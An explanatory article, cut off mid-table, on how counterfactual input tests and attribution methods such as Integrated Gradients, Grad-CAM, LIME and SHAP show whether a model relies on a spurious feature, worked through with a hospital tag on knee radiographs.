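# Counterfactual Input Tests and Attribution Maps as Evidence of Which Features a Model Uses

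## What it means for a model to rely on a feature

A trained model is a function that takes an input, such as an image or a row of a table, and returns an output, such as a diagnosis or a risk score. A feature is any part or property of the input that a person can name and vary, such as a pixel, a table column or the background of a photograph. Developers, buyers and regulators often need to know which features a model uses, because a model can produce the right output using a feature that should be irrelevant. To find out, they commonly either change a feature and observe the output, or compute a score for every feature and interpret the scores as importance.

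Suppose a neural network reads knee radiographs and grades each one for arthritis, from 0 (healthy) to 4 (severe). Some of the radiographs carry a hospital tag, a few letters in the corner of the image. The example comes from *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), in which Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues describe a hypothetical engineer who receives a finished network without being told that it detects arthritis from the tag. They also created a version with hand radiographs, pasting a tag onto the images of children before puberty and training networks to estimate bone age from the resulting images. If the hospital wants to make the safety claim that the tag does not affect the knee network's grades, what evidence would support it?

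### Why test accuracy cannot settle it

Test accuracy can't always show which feature a model relies on. Suppose half the patients have arthritis, and the tag appears on 95% of the arthritic knees and 5% of the healthy ones because the hospital that prints it gets the bad cases. If the developer splits the images at random into a training set and a test set, both have those proportions, and a rule that reads the tag and ignores the knee scores 95% on the test set. If the proportions were 100% and 0%, the tag rule would give the same answer as a flawless reading of the joint on every test image, and testing on more images of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two.

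In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network on a toy task, telling stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features could be used to solve the task: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but no better than chance once the shapes moved, so it had learned position. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it works on data like the training data but fails elsewhere.

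A test set from a different hospital is better, but only if the tag doesn't predict the diagnosis there too. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) warned that the same shortcut can occur in both internal and external data, in which case the external test won't reveal it either. *Mask of Truth* later compared networks' performance on medical images with different regions masked out. For glaucoma, the performance figures gave no sign of shortcut learning, which the paper treats as a case where it can go undetected.

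Successful prediction also does not show that a proper basis for the prediction exists. Dartmouth Health researchers trained networks on knee radiographs to identify patients who avoid beer or refried beans, though neither habit is visible in a knee. Medical Independent (2025) quotes an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Both results are modest but above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

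A tag can come to predict a disease through either of two routes described in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021). One is confounding, where a common cause drives both. For example, a referral hospital might attract severe cases and also print the tag. The other is selection, where the way cases enter the dataset creates the link. If a curator keeps only severe cases from the tagging hospital and only routine check-ups from everywhere else, the tag will be strongly associated with the disease even if patients at all the hospitals are equally ill. The introduction to *RoentMod*, which presents a tool for making edited chest X-rays, gives an everyday example. Intensive-care patients and outpatients differ both in how their images look and in how often they have the disease, so a marker for the patient's left side can come to predict the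 ward, and therefore the diagnosis.

### A definition by comparison

Feature reliance concerns what the model would output if one thing were different. Write x for a radiograph, f(x) for the network's output on it, and x′ for a counterfactual input: a copy of x that differs from it only in the tag. The network relies on the tag, for that radiograph, if

f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The main difficulty is changing only the tag. Tagged and untagged patients also differ in hospital, scanner and how ill they are, and any of these differences could explain a difference in grades. The definition therefore calls for an intervention, which sets the tag to a chosen value and holds the rest of the image fixed, rather than an observation of whichever tag the image already has.

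Non-reliance requires a stronger claim. Veitch and colleagues call a model counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing the feature from any possible value to any other leaves the output the same, except in a set of cases with probability zero. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives a version for tabular data in its Dummy axiom, which treats a feature as unused if changing its value never changes the output, whatever values the other features have.

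An analyst can partly check this on ordinary data, without interventions. Arthritis affects the radiograph and not the reverse, and for that causal structure Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant model's output must be statistically independent of the tag among patients with the same true diagnosis. So if the network grades tagged knees higher than untagged knees of equal severity, that is evidence against invariance, provided the assumed causal structure is right. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a network that meets it may still depend on the tag. Veitch and colleagues regard this gap as a basic limitation of observational data. For a hospital tag, an analyst can get around it by making an x′ with image-editing software, though the quality of the edit is a separate problem.

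The definition doesn't settle whether relying on the tag is wrong. A spurious feature is one that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper bearing on the task. What counts as "proper" is a human judgement, which experiments on the network can't settle. Adebayo and colleagues leave it to domain experts, and Veitch and colleagues to the analyst who knows the application. The hospital's initials are easy to judge as spurious. A marker recording that the patient stood during the exposure is harder to judge, because standing changes how the joint space looks and a radiologist might want the network to take that into account.

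### One radiograph and many

Local reliance is a model's reliance on a feature for a single input, which is what a patient cares about. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) raise this kind of question in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* when they ask whether a model uses a watermark on an X-ray to predict disease. Population reliance is an average over many inputs, and this average can be defined in more than one way.

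To compute a network's spurious score, Adebayo and colleagues take images that lack the tag and that the network does not already place in the class associated with it, add the tag, and record the share that move into that class. They label a network "spurious" if its score exceeds 0.85 and "normal" if it stays below 0.1 for every class and every artefact they tested. These are working thresholds for an experiment. The lower one is generous for hospital use, because a "normal" network could still change its answer for nine in a hundred such patients.

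Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure lost accuracy instead. Their "model reliance" is the model's expected loss when the feature's value comes from another randomly drawn case, divided by its ordinary expected loss. A ratio of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the loss. A ratio of 1 means that scrambling leaves the loss unchanged, but the model may still use the feature. For example, scrambling the tag could correct some wrong grades and make an equal number of right ones wrong, which would change individual patients' grades but not the error rate.

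Whether the network uses the tag and how much it uses it are separate questions, and the answer to the second depends on the measure used. Whether the use causes harm is a third question, which depends on facts outside the network. At the referral hospital, the tag may keep predicting arthritis for years, and the grades may be fine. But if a clinic that prints the tag on every image adopts the network, healthy knees will start to get high grades. Even within one hospital, the size of the effect doesn't determine the harm. A shift of one grade matters a great deal if it moves a patient from grade 2 to grade 3 and surgeons operate from grade 3 upwards, whereas a shift in predicted probability from 0.70 to 0.95 doesn't affect treatment if the cut-off is 0.5.

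A finding about whether a model relies on a feature applies only to the trained model that was tested. Fisher and colleagues stress that many models can fit the same data almost equally well while relying on different features. If a developer retrains the network on the same radiographs and gets the same accuracy, the new network may use the tag differently, so the old test result does not apply to it.

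### Using, causing and correlating

Whether a model uses a feature is a different question from whether that feature matters for the disease, though the two are easy to confuse. The tag doesn't cause arthritis but can still affect the grade the network gives, while an old injury can cause arthritis without leaving anything on the film that the network picks up. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) separates the two questions by treating the model's inputs as causes of its output, regardless of the causal relations among the things those inputs represent.

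A feature can correlate with the output without affecting it. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where each feature is 0 or 1 and the two always agree in the data. Then x₂ predicts the output perfectly, but setting x₂ by hand has no effect on it. If x₁ is the state of the joint and x₂ is the tag, the network is safe. If they are swapped, it is the network the hospital fears, yet the ordinary data look identical.

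In real data too, correlations between features can make it unclear which ones a model uses. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. One way of computing importance scores still gave body mass index credit, because it correlates with features that the model does use. They do not consider this a mistake, because different purposes need different scores. Scores that are "true to the data" suit a biologist looking for genes, who cares much more about the mechanism in nature than about any particular model, while a rejected loan applicant needs scores that are "true to the model". The claim about the hospital tag is about the model, so it also needs evidence that is true to the model.

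### Two families of evidence

A counterfactual input test applies the definition directly. The tester takes a set of radiographs, makes a copy of each with the tag added, removed or replaced, runs the network on both versions, and records how the output changes. A common summary is the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the predicted class changes. The test doesn't require access to the network's internals, but the tester has to think of the tag in advance. The edited images also have to be realistic enough that the output doesn't change merely because the input is off-distribution, meaning unlike anything the network was trained on or will receive in use.

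An attribution method takes one radiograph and gives every feature a score, meant to express that feature's contribution to the output. For images, the scores are usually shown as a saliency map, a heat map laid over the pixels. Gradient saliency scores a pixel by how steeply the output changes in response to a tiny change in that pixel. Integrated Gradients accumulates these responses along a path from a reference image to the actual one. SHAP averages a feature's effect over all sets of the other features. A bright patch in the corner of the map might reveal the tag even if nobody suspected it beforehand, but someone still has to infer from the patch what the model relies on. The eye photographs in *Mask of Truth* illustrate one way this inference can fail, since a network can respond to the correct region of an image but use the wrong property of what is there.

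### Claims, evidence and the trouble with "does not"

Safety engineers have terms for that step. The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard *Systems and software engineering* (2022) defines an assurance case as an auditable document that presents an argument for a claim, based on tangible evidence, in a given context. The claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "the tag does not affect the grade". The evidence is something an auditor can inspect, such as a test log. The argument connects the two through a series of claims, each supported by further claims and ultimately by evidence, as described in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) attach a warrant to each inference, a separate justification for why the premise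 supports the conclusion.

Suppose the hospital's evidence is a log of 1,000 radiographs, each run with and without the tag, on which no grade changed. Inferring the claim from this log requires assuming that the edited tags look like printed ones, that the 1,000 patients resemble future patients, and that the tested network is the version the hospital will run. ISO/IEC/IEEE list the inference, the context and the evidence itself as sources of uncertainty, and all three are uncertain here. An argument from attributions also needs warrants. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial analysis that interpreted near-zero Shapley values (the quantity behind SHAP) as showing that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patient survival. They dispute that interpretation on mathematical grounds.

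A single radiograph is enough to show that the network uses the tag, provided the edit changed only the tag and the output moved. Showing that the network does not use the tag is harder, because that claim covers every radiograph the network could be given, every position and typeface of the tag, and every combination with other features. The tag might matter only on underexposed films, for example. If editing the tag flips no grades in 1,000 randomly chosen radiographs, the true flip rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. In a group of hospitals that grades 50,000 knees a year, that rate would mean 150 grades changed because of the tag. Even if the tag had no effect on any radiograph, the network could still recognise the hospital by its scanner.

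Formal scoring of confidence does not remove the asymmetry. Herd and colleagues convert counts of favourable and unfavourable evidence into degrees of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With their usual settings, 999 unchanged grades and one flip give a belief of 0.997 and a disbelief of 0.001. Those scores are reasonable for the claim that the tag rarely changes the grade, but not for the claim that it never does, which the one flip refutes. A hospital that wants a defensible claim has to state its limits, saying that for this version of the network, on knee radiographs from these hospitals, adding or removing this tag changes the grade in fewer than 3 cases in 1,000. It then needs clinicians to argue that 3 in 1,000 is tolerable.

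## How attribution methods score features

Two attribution methods can give the hospital tag different scores on the same radiograph, for the same network, with no mistake in either calculation, because they compute different quantities. A toy model small enough to work by hand shows how they differ. Let x₁ be the narrowing of the joint space and x₂ the tag, each running from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), and let the grade be

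f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₁x₂.

A narrowed joint without a tag gets grade 2, a tag on a healthy knee gets grade 0, and the two together get grade 3. The patient has both, so x = (1, 1), and erasing the tag would lower the grade from 3 to 2.

### Gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad

Gradient saliency measures steepness as the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ at the actual input. For a neural network, software computes all the derivatives at once by backpropagation. It runs the network forward on the input, then works back from the output layer by layer, using the chain rule to multiply derivatives. In the toy model, the derivatives are 2 + x₂ and x₁, so the scores are (3, 1).

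The original saliency map scored each pixel in a colour image by the largest absolute derivative among the pixel's three values, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Absolute values discard the sign, so a map of this kind can't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the output.

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, giving xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. The idea comes from linear models, where the derivative is the coefficient and xᵢ times the derivative is what the feature adds to the output. For the patient, both values are 1, so the scores stay at (3, 1). They add up to 4 rather than the grade of 3 because both scores include the full value of x₁x₂.

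Raw gradient maps of images tend to look speckled. SmoothGrad averages the map over N copies of the input with random noise added:

SGᵢ(x) = (1/N) · Σⱼ ∂f(x + gⱼ)/∂xᵢ,

where each gⱼ is a fresh draw of noise with standard deviation σ. The score measures average sensitivity in a neighbourhood of the radiograph instead of sensitivity at one point. A larger σ gives a steadier map that is less specific to the actual image. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, add a detail that matters to anyone interpreting the result. The average of signed derivatives is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model, but many maps average absolute values, and that average is not the gradient of any blurred version.

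### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

A gradient can be zero for a feature that determines the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature example:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The rectified linear unit, ReLU, outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 its derivative is therefore 0, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. This effect is called saturation. If x were the contrast of a tag in an image, printing the tag slightly fainter would not change the output, but erasing it would reduce the output to 0.

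Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) write in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that gradient times input can address saturation, but it doesn't here, because the input of 2 times the derivative of 0 is 0. SmoothGrad helps only if its noise is large enough to reach the sloped part of the curve. The average derivative is about 0.02 with σ = 0.5 and about 0.16 with σ = 1. The derivative can also be misleadingly small where the curve isn't perfectly flat. Sarpong and Commey give the example of f(x) = 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ at x = 1, where the output is 0.993 above its value at 0 but the derivative is only 0.034.

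Integrated Gradients, the remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, accumulates the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. The baseline is a reference input meant to represent the absence of the features, such as a black image. The score is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In words, it is the feature's distance from the baseline times its average derivative on the way. In the saturated example with baseline 0, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average is ½, the distance is 2, and the score is 1, which is the whole change in the output.

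For the knee, take (0, 0) as the baseline, a healthy joint with no tag. The line to (1, 1) consists of the points (α, α), so

IG₁ = ∫₀¹ (2 + α) dα = 2.5

IG₂ = ∫₀¹ α dα = 0.5.

Software replaces the integral with a sum over m equally spaced points. If the only point is the input itself and the baseline is zero, the method reduces to gradient times input and gives (3, 1) again. With ten points it gives (2.55, 0.55). Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to come within 5% of the integral for most of their networks, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise developers to check that the scores add up to the change in output and to use more points if they don't.

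### Completeness, linearity and the choice of baseline

That check works because Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, the property that the scores sum to the output minus the output at the baseline:

Σᵢ φᵢ = f(x) − f(x′),

with φᵢ standing for the score of feature i. Each small step along the line changes the output by the sum, over features, of the derivative times the step in that feature, and all the steps together take the output from f(x′) to f(x). For the knee, 2.5 + 0.5 = 3 − 0.

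Linearity means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores: φ(a·f₁ + b·f₂) = a·φ(f₁) + b·φ(f₂). We can therefore get the same answer by scoring the model's parts separately and adding the results. The part 2x₁ gives (2, 0), the part x₁x₂ gives (½, ½) because its two features play identical roles, and the total is (2.5, 0.5). Plain gradients are also linear, but they aren't complete.

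Completeness fixes the total and leaves the split open, and the split depends heavily on the baseline. Here are the Integrated Gradients scores for the same patient and the same model from three baselines:

| Baseline | Grade at baseline | Score for narrowing | Score for tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy joint, no tag (0, 0) | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Healthy joint, tag (0, 1) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Narrowed joint, no tag (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 |

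All three rows are correct, and each compares the patient's radiograph with a different baseline. The baseline in the last row is the same radiograph with the tag erased. Only the tag differs, so its score must, by completeness, equal the change in the model's output that a counterfactual input test would measure. The baseline in the middle row already has the tag, so the tag accounts for none of the difference in output.

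Changing the baseline can even change the sign of a feature's score. With a baseline of (0, 2), meaning a healthy joint and a tag of double strength, the scores are (3.5, −0.5). This also happens in practice. Sarpong and Commey report work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which switching from a zero baseline to an average baseline could change the sign of most features' scores.

Researchers don't agree on a baseline for images. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that gives an output near zero and carries no signal, and they used a black image for object recognition and for eye photographs. Sarpong and Commey call the zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images and prefer a blurred or average one. One concern is that, with a black baseline, any pixel that is black in the radiograph has xᵢ − xᵢ′ = 0 and scores exactly 0, however the network uses it. The score of a tag with black letters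 on a white box would therefore come entirely from the box. Expected Gradients, a variant of the method, avoids picking a single baseline by averaging the scores over many baselines from the training data.

### Guided Backpropagation

Springenberg and colleagues introduced Guided Backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) to get cleaner pictures of what activates a network. The procedure is ordinary backpropagation with one altered rule at every ReLU unit. Let z be the value that entered the unit on the forward pass and g the gradient that arrives from the layer above on the way back. Then

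ordinary backpropagation passes on g if z > 0, and 0 otherwise;

Guided Backpropagation passes on g if z > 0 and g > 0, and 0 otherwise.

So it sets every negative gradient entry to zero at each ReLU. Three units show the effect:

| Forward value z | Arriving gradient g | Ordinary rule | Guided rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 |

*White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) shows that Guided Backpropagation produces a slightly sharper heat map with fewer high-scoring pixels. However, the map is no longer the derivative of the output. Take a network that computes ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂), at (1, 1). The gradient is (1, −1), but Guided Backpropagation replaces the −1 arriving at the second ReLU with 0 and returns (1, 0), even though setting x₂ to 0 would raise the output from 0 to 1.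 Wang and colleagues call this failure to show negative influence a clear drawback.

The scores also depend on how the network computes its output. If the network computed x₁ − x₂ directly, with no ReLU units, the altered rule would never apply and the scores would be (1, −1), even though the two networks give the same output for every non-negative input. It is hard to say what such a score measures about the output. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights, the maps barely changed.

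### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM scores regions instead of pixels. It applies to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces an activation map, a grid of how strongly it responded at each place. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) use the last convolutional layer, reasoning that its filters respond to object parts and its maps still record where those parts are.

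The calculation for a class c, say "severe arthritis", has two steps. Write y for the score the network gives that class and Aᵏ for the activation map of filter k, with Z positions. Grad-CAM first gives each filter a weight, its average gradient over the grid, and then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

The map L measures how strongly each region activates filters that raise the class score. Software then enlarges the map to the image's size.

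Suppose one filter responds to narrowed joints and has weight 0.5, and another responds to printed letters and has weight −0.2. At the joint, their activations are 4 and 0, so the weighted sum is 2. In the corner with the tag, they are 0 and 5, so the sum is −1, which the final ReLU changes to 0. The corner is therefore blank on the map for "severe", even though the tag lowers that score. Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because they wanted only regions that support the class, and they found that maps without it sometimes highlighted other things. Someone looking for a tag that makes the network underrate arthritis would also have to examine the maps for the milder grades.

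Grad-CAM is also coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the grid is 14 by 14, so each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels on an image 224 pixels wide. A small tag can therefore share its cell with tissue. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged map by the Guided Backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

### LIME

The methods so far differentiate the network. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) only runs it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, describe the version for images. Software first divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of adjoining pixels. It makes many altered copies, in each of which some superpixels keep their appearance and the rest take the average of neighbouring pixels, and it records the network's output on every copy. Finally it fits a linear model g that predicts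 the output from which patches were kept:

minimise Σ_z π(z) · [f(x_z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g), with g(z) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ.

Here z has a one for each patch kept and a zero for each patch replaced, x_z is the resulting altered image, π(z) gives more weight to altered images closer to the original, and Ω penalises complicated explanations. The scores are the coefficients φᵢ, which measure how much each patch matters in the best linear approximation of the network near this image.

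The user chooses what counts as "around", and the scores depend on that choice. The toy model has four possible copies, with grades of 0 (neither feature), 2 (narrowing only), 0 (tag only) and 3 (both). With equal weights and no penalty, the fitted scores are 2.5 for narrowing and 0.5 for the tag. If each removed feature halves a copy's weight instead, the scores become 2.67 and 0.67. The linear model also predicts slightly less than the actual grade of 3, giving 2.75 with equal weights and 2.89 with the halved weights, so the scores and the constant φ₀ don't add up to 3.

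### SHAP and its two versions

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, fixes that mismatch with the Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory that divides a joint payoff among players. The players are the features, and the payoff v(S) for any set S of features is the model's output, or expected output, when the features in S have their actual values and the others are missing. As features are added to S one at a time, each is credited with the change it makes to v(S). This credit depends on the order in which the features are added, so SHAP averages it over all orders.

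With (0, 0) as the baseline, the knee has two orders:

| Order | Credit to narrowing | Credit to tag |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing, then tag | 2 − 0 = 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Tag, then narrowing | 3 − 0 = 3 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Average | 2.5 | 0.5 |

For M features the same average is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. SHAP satisfies completeness, because in every order the credits add up to the full change from v(∅), the value with everything missing, to f(x). It also satisfies linearity.

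SHAP matches Integrated Gradients here because the interaction is a simple product. Sundararajan and colleagues show that the two methods can differ, using f = min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). x₁ is always the smaller value along the straight line from baseline to input, so Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0), whereas SHAP gives (½, ½). They concede that preferring one answer seems somewhat subjective. They also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its kind that treats interchangeable features alike, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove four replacement results, each showing that a different set of axioms uniquely identifies Integrated Gradients within a restricted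 class of methods.

An exact SHAP calculation needs v for all 2ᴹ sets, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible above 20 features. Kernel SHAP samples the sets and fits LIME's linear model to them, but with weights that Lundberg and Lee derived so that a fit to every set returns the Shapley values:

π(z) = (M − 1) / [C(M, |z|) · |z| · (M − |z|)],

where |z| is the number of features kept and C(M, |z|) is the number of ways to choose them. The weight is infinite when all or none are kept, which forces the linear model to match the network exactly at those two points. Tree SHAP, for models built from decision trees, gets exact values quickly by exploiting the structure of the trees.

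None of this settles what "missing" means. A network can't accept a radiograph with no value for the tag, so something has to fill the gap, and there are two main ways to do it. Interventional SHAP draws the missing features from reference data independently of the features kept:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

Conditional SHAP draws them from cases that share the kept values:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

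Imagine that half the hospital's patients have a narrowed joint and a tag, and the other half have neither. The average grade is 1.5. The versions then come apart:

| Features kept | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Narrowing | 2.5 | 3 |
| Tag | 1.5 | 3 |
| Both | 3 | 3 |
| **SHAP score for narrowing** | **1.25** | **0.75** |
| **SHAP score for tag** | **0.25** | **0.75** |

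The conditional version gives the tag as much credit as the narrowing, because keeping the tag implies a narrowed joint. Body mass index received credit the same way in a mortality model that didn't include it. In the interventional version, keeping the tag leaves the joint narrowed in half the draws, the same share as in the whole population.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation, then simplified the computation by assuming that features are independent, which gives the interventional version. A report that mentions only "SHAP values" therefore leaves it unclear which version was used. According to Sarpong and Commey, Kernel SHAP is interventional by default, while Tree SHAP has an interventional setting and another that estimates conditional expectations from the training data.

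Janzing and colleagues favour the interventional version because the conditional one mixes association with causation. According to Sarpong and Commey, Aas, Jullum and Løland favour the conditional version for risk management because the interventional one runs the model on combinations of features that never occur. A tagged healthy knee would be such a combination at this hospital. The interventional version better fits the hospital's question about what its network does with the tag, because it sets features directly.

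### Altered inputs and access to the model

Like a counterfactual input test, SHAP and LIME run the model on altered inputs. So does occlusion, an older method that covers one patch of the image at a time and records f(x) minus the output on the covered image. SHAP and LIME differ from a counterfactual input test in that they average over many alterations and divide the result among the features. For example, erasing the toy patient's tag changes the output by one grade. SHAP averages that 1 with the 0 that the tag contributes when the joint is healthy, which gives a score of 0.5, although erasing the tag would not change the output by 0.5 in either case. Sarpong and Commey found published papers that treat a score as how much the prediction would change if the feature rose by one unit, but no standard method supports that reading without further assumptions.

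Occlusion is closer to a counterfactual test, because each of its scores comes from a single comparison. For the toy patient, its scores are (3, 1), which add up to 4, as the gradient times input scores do. But occlusion covers each patch in turn, usually with a plain fill instead of a realistic edit.

What an auditor can compute depends on access. If the manufacturer offers the knee network only as an online service that returns grades, most of the gradient methods are out of reach:

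| Method | Access needed | Work for one image |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input | Weights | One forward and one backward pass |
| SmoothGrad | Weights | One such pair per noisy copy |
| Integrated Gradients | Weights, a baseline | Usually 20 to 300 such pairs |
| Guided Backpropagation | Weights, control of the backward pass | One such pair |
| Grad-CAM | Weights, a convolutional layer | One forward and a partial backward pass |
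| LIME | Queries | One query per altered copy |
| Kernel SHAP | Queries, reference data | One query per sampled set and reference case |
| Tree SHAP | The trees themselves | One pass through the trees |
| Occlusion | Queries | One query per patch, plus the original |

An auditor could estimate a gradient from queries by slightly changing one pixel at a time, if the service returned scores precise enough to show the difference. Even a small image of 100 by 100 pixels would require 10,000 extra queries, and Integrated Gradients would require that many at each step between the baseline and the image. Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM can't be estimated this way because they use values from inside the network.

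### Which methods people use now

Sarpong and Commey recommend methods by type of model, based on a literature search that ended in April 2025. Their first choice for tabular data is Tree SHAP. For convolutional image networks, they list Grad-CAM and its successor HiResCAM for regions, and Integrated Gradients and Expected Gradients for pixels. Their recommendations don't include Guided Backpropagation. For text classifiers, they list LIME, Integrated Gradients and methods designed for transformers, the dominant design for language models. They treat attribution for large language models as largely an open problem, because the same prompt can produce different text, gradients take a lot of computation at that size, and the right unit to score could be a word fragment, a passage or a whole document.

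Counts of actual use are narrower in scope but show the same pattern. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, a systematic review, Grad-CAM accounts for 36 of 76 recorded uses of an explanation method and SHAP for 6. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* found Grad-CAM or a closely related method in 21 of 32 studies, and Integrated Gradients or conventional saliency in 4. The pattern is different among text specialists. Of 15 experts interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 8 had used SHAP, 7 had used LIME, and 6 had used gradient-based methods such as Integrated Gradients, mostly to supplement SHAP and LIME or compare with them.

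The medical reviews count published studies, and manufacturers may do something different with products on sale. Many studies also use no attribution method. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* covers 127 studies of classifiers for photographs of the mouth. Of these, 31 used Grad-CAM and 80 described no explanation method.

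## How counterfactual input tests work and where they go wrong

A counterfactual input test needs less mathematics than an attribution method. Most of the work goes into making the inputs, which is also where most mistakes happen. For the hospital, those inputs are pairs of radiographs that differ only in the tag.

### The procedure on 1,000 radiographs

"The tag" is too vague to test, so the tester has to specify its letters, typeface, size, brightness and corner, and whether the test will add it, remove it or replace it with another hospital's. These are different experiments because adding a tag covers part of the film, while removing one requires the tester to make up what was underneath.

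Next, the tester chooses the population of inputs. In the toy model f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₁x₂, the tag raises the grade only when the joint is narrowed, so a tester who used only healthy knees would find no effect. Sampling at random from the patients the claim covers avoids this problem, provided the sample includes enough knees of each severity to report their results separately.

The tester then makes pairs, each consisting of an original and a copy with the tag added. Everything except the tag has to stay the same, including things people can't see. If the tester saves the tagged copy as a compressed file and leaves the original uncompressed, for example, every pair also differs in compression. The tester then runs the same version of the network on both members of each pair and records the grade and any numerical score behind it. If the software has a random element, it's worth running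 the originals twice to see how often the grade changes without an edit.

Write c(x) for the predicted class, s(x) for a numerical output, and xᵢ′ for the edited copy of radiograph xᵢ. The usual measures over n pairs are

flip rate = (1/n) · (number of pairs with c(xᵢ′) ≠ c(xᵢ))

mean change = (1/n) · Σᵢ [s(xᵢ′) − s(xᵢ)]

mean absolute change = (1/n) · Σᵢ |s(xᵢ′) − s(xᵢ)|

largest change = maxᵢ |s(xᵢ′) − s(xᵢ)|.

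Malarkkan, Wang and Fu (2026), in *Vision*, use the mean absolute change to check explanations. They count an explanation as unfaithful if it names a feature but large changes to that feature barely change the output.

Here is an invented result for 1,000 untagged radiographs, using the grade itself as the numerical output:

| Change in grade when the tester adds the tag | Radiographs |
|---|---|
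| Down by 1 | 8 |
| None | 940 |
| Up by 1 | 48 |
| Up by 2 | 4 |

The flip rate is 60 in 1,000, or 6%. The mean change is (−8 + 48 + 8)/1,000 = 0.048 of a grade, the mean absolute change is 0.064, and the largest change is 2 grades. If the radiographs are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the flip rate is about 4.7% to 7.6%.

A hospital that saw only the mean change would probably conclude that the tag hardly matters, even though four patients' grades changed by two. The overall flip rate can also hide differences between groups. Suppose 300 of the knees had a narrowed joint and accounted for 55 of the 60 flips. The flip rate would be 18% for those knees and 0.7% for the rest. If surgeons operate at grade 3 or above, the hospital will also want a separate count of patients who moved from grade 2 to grade 3.

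The flip rate also misses changes in the score that are too small to change the prediction. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) analyses a linear model in which a proper feature and several shortcuts each push the score towards one class or the other. Suppose the joint contributes 3 points towards "severe", the tag 2 and a scanner's border 2, and the model predicts "severe" whenever the total is positive. The total is then 7. Reversing either the tag or the border alone lowers it by 4, to 3, so each edit has a flip rate of zero. Reversing both lowers the total to −1 and changes the diagnosis. Alavi therefore ranks edits by mean absolute change in the score and warns against stopping once no edit flips a prediction.

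### Ways of making the change

A hospital tag is an unusually easy feature to edit, since someone put it on top of the image in the first place. Other features need other methods, and each method tends to alter something besides the feature:

| Method | What else may change |
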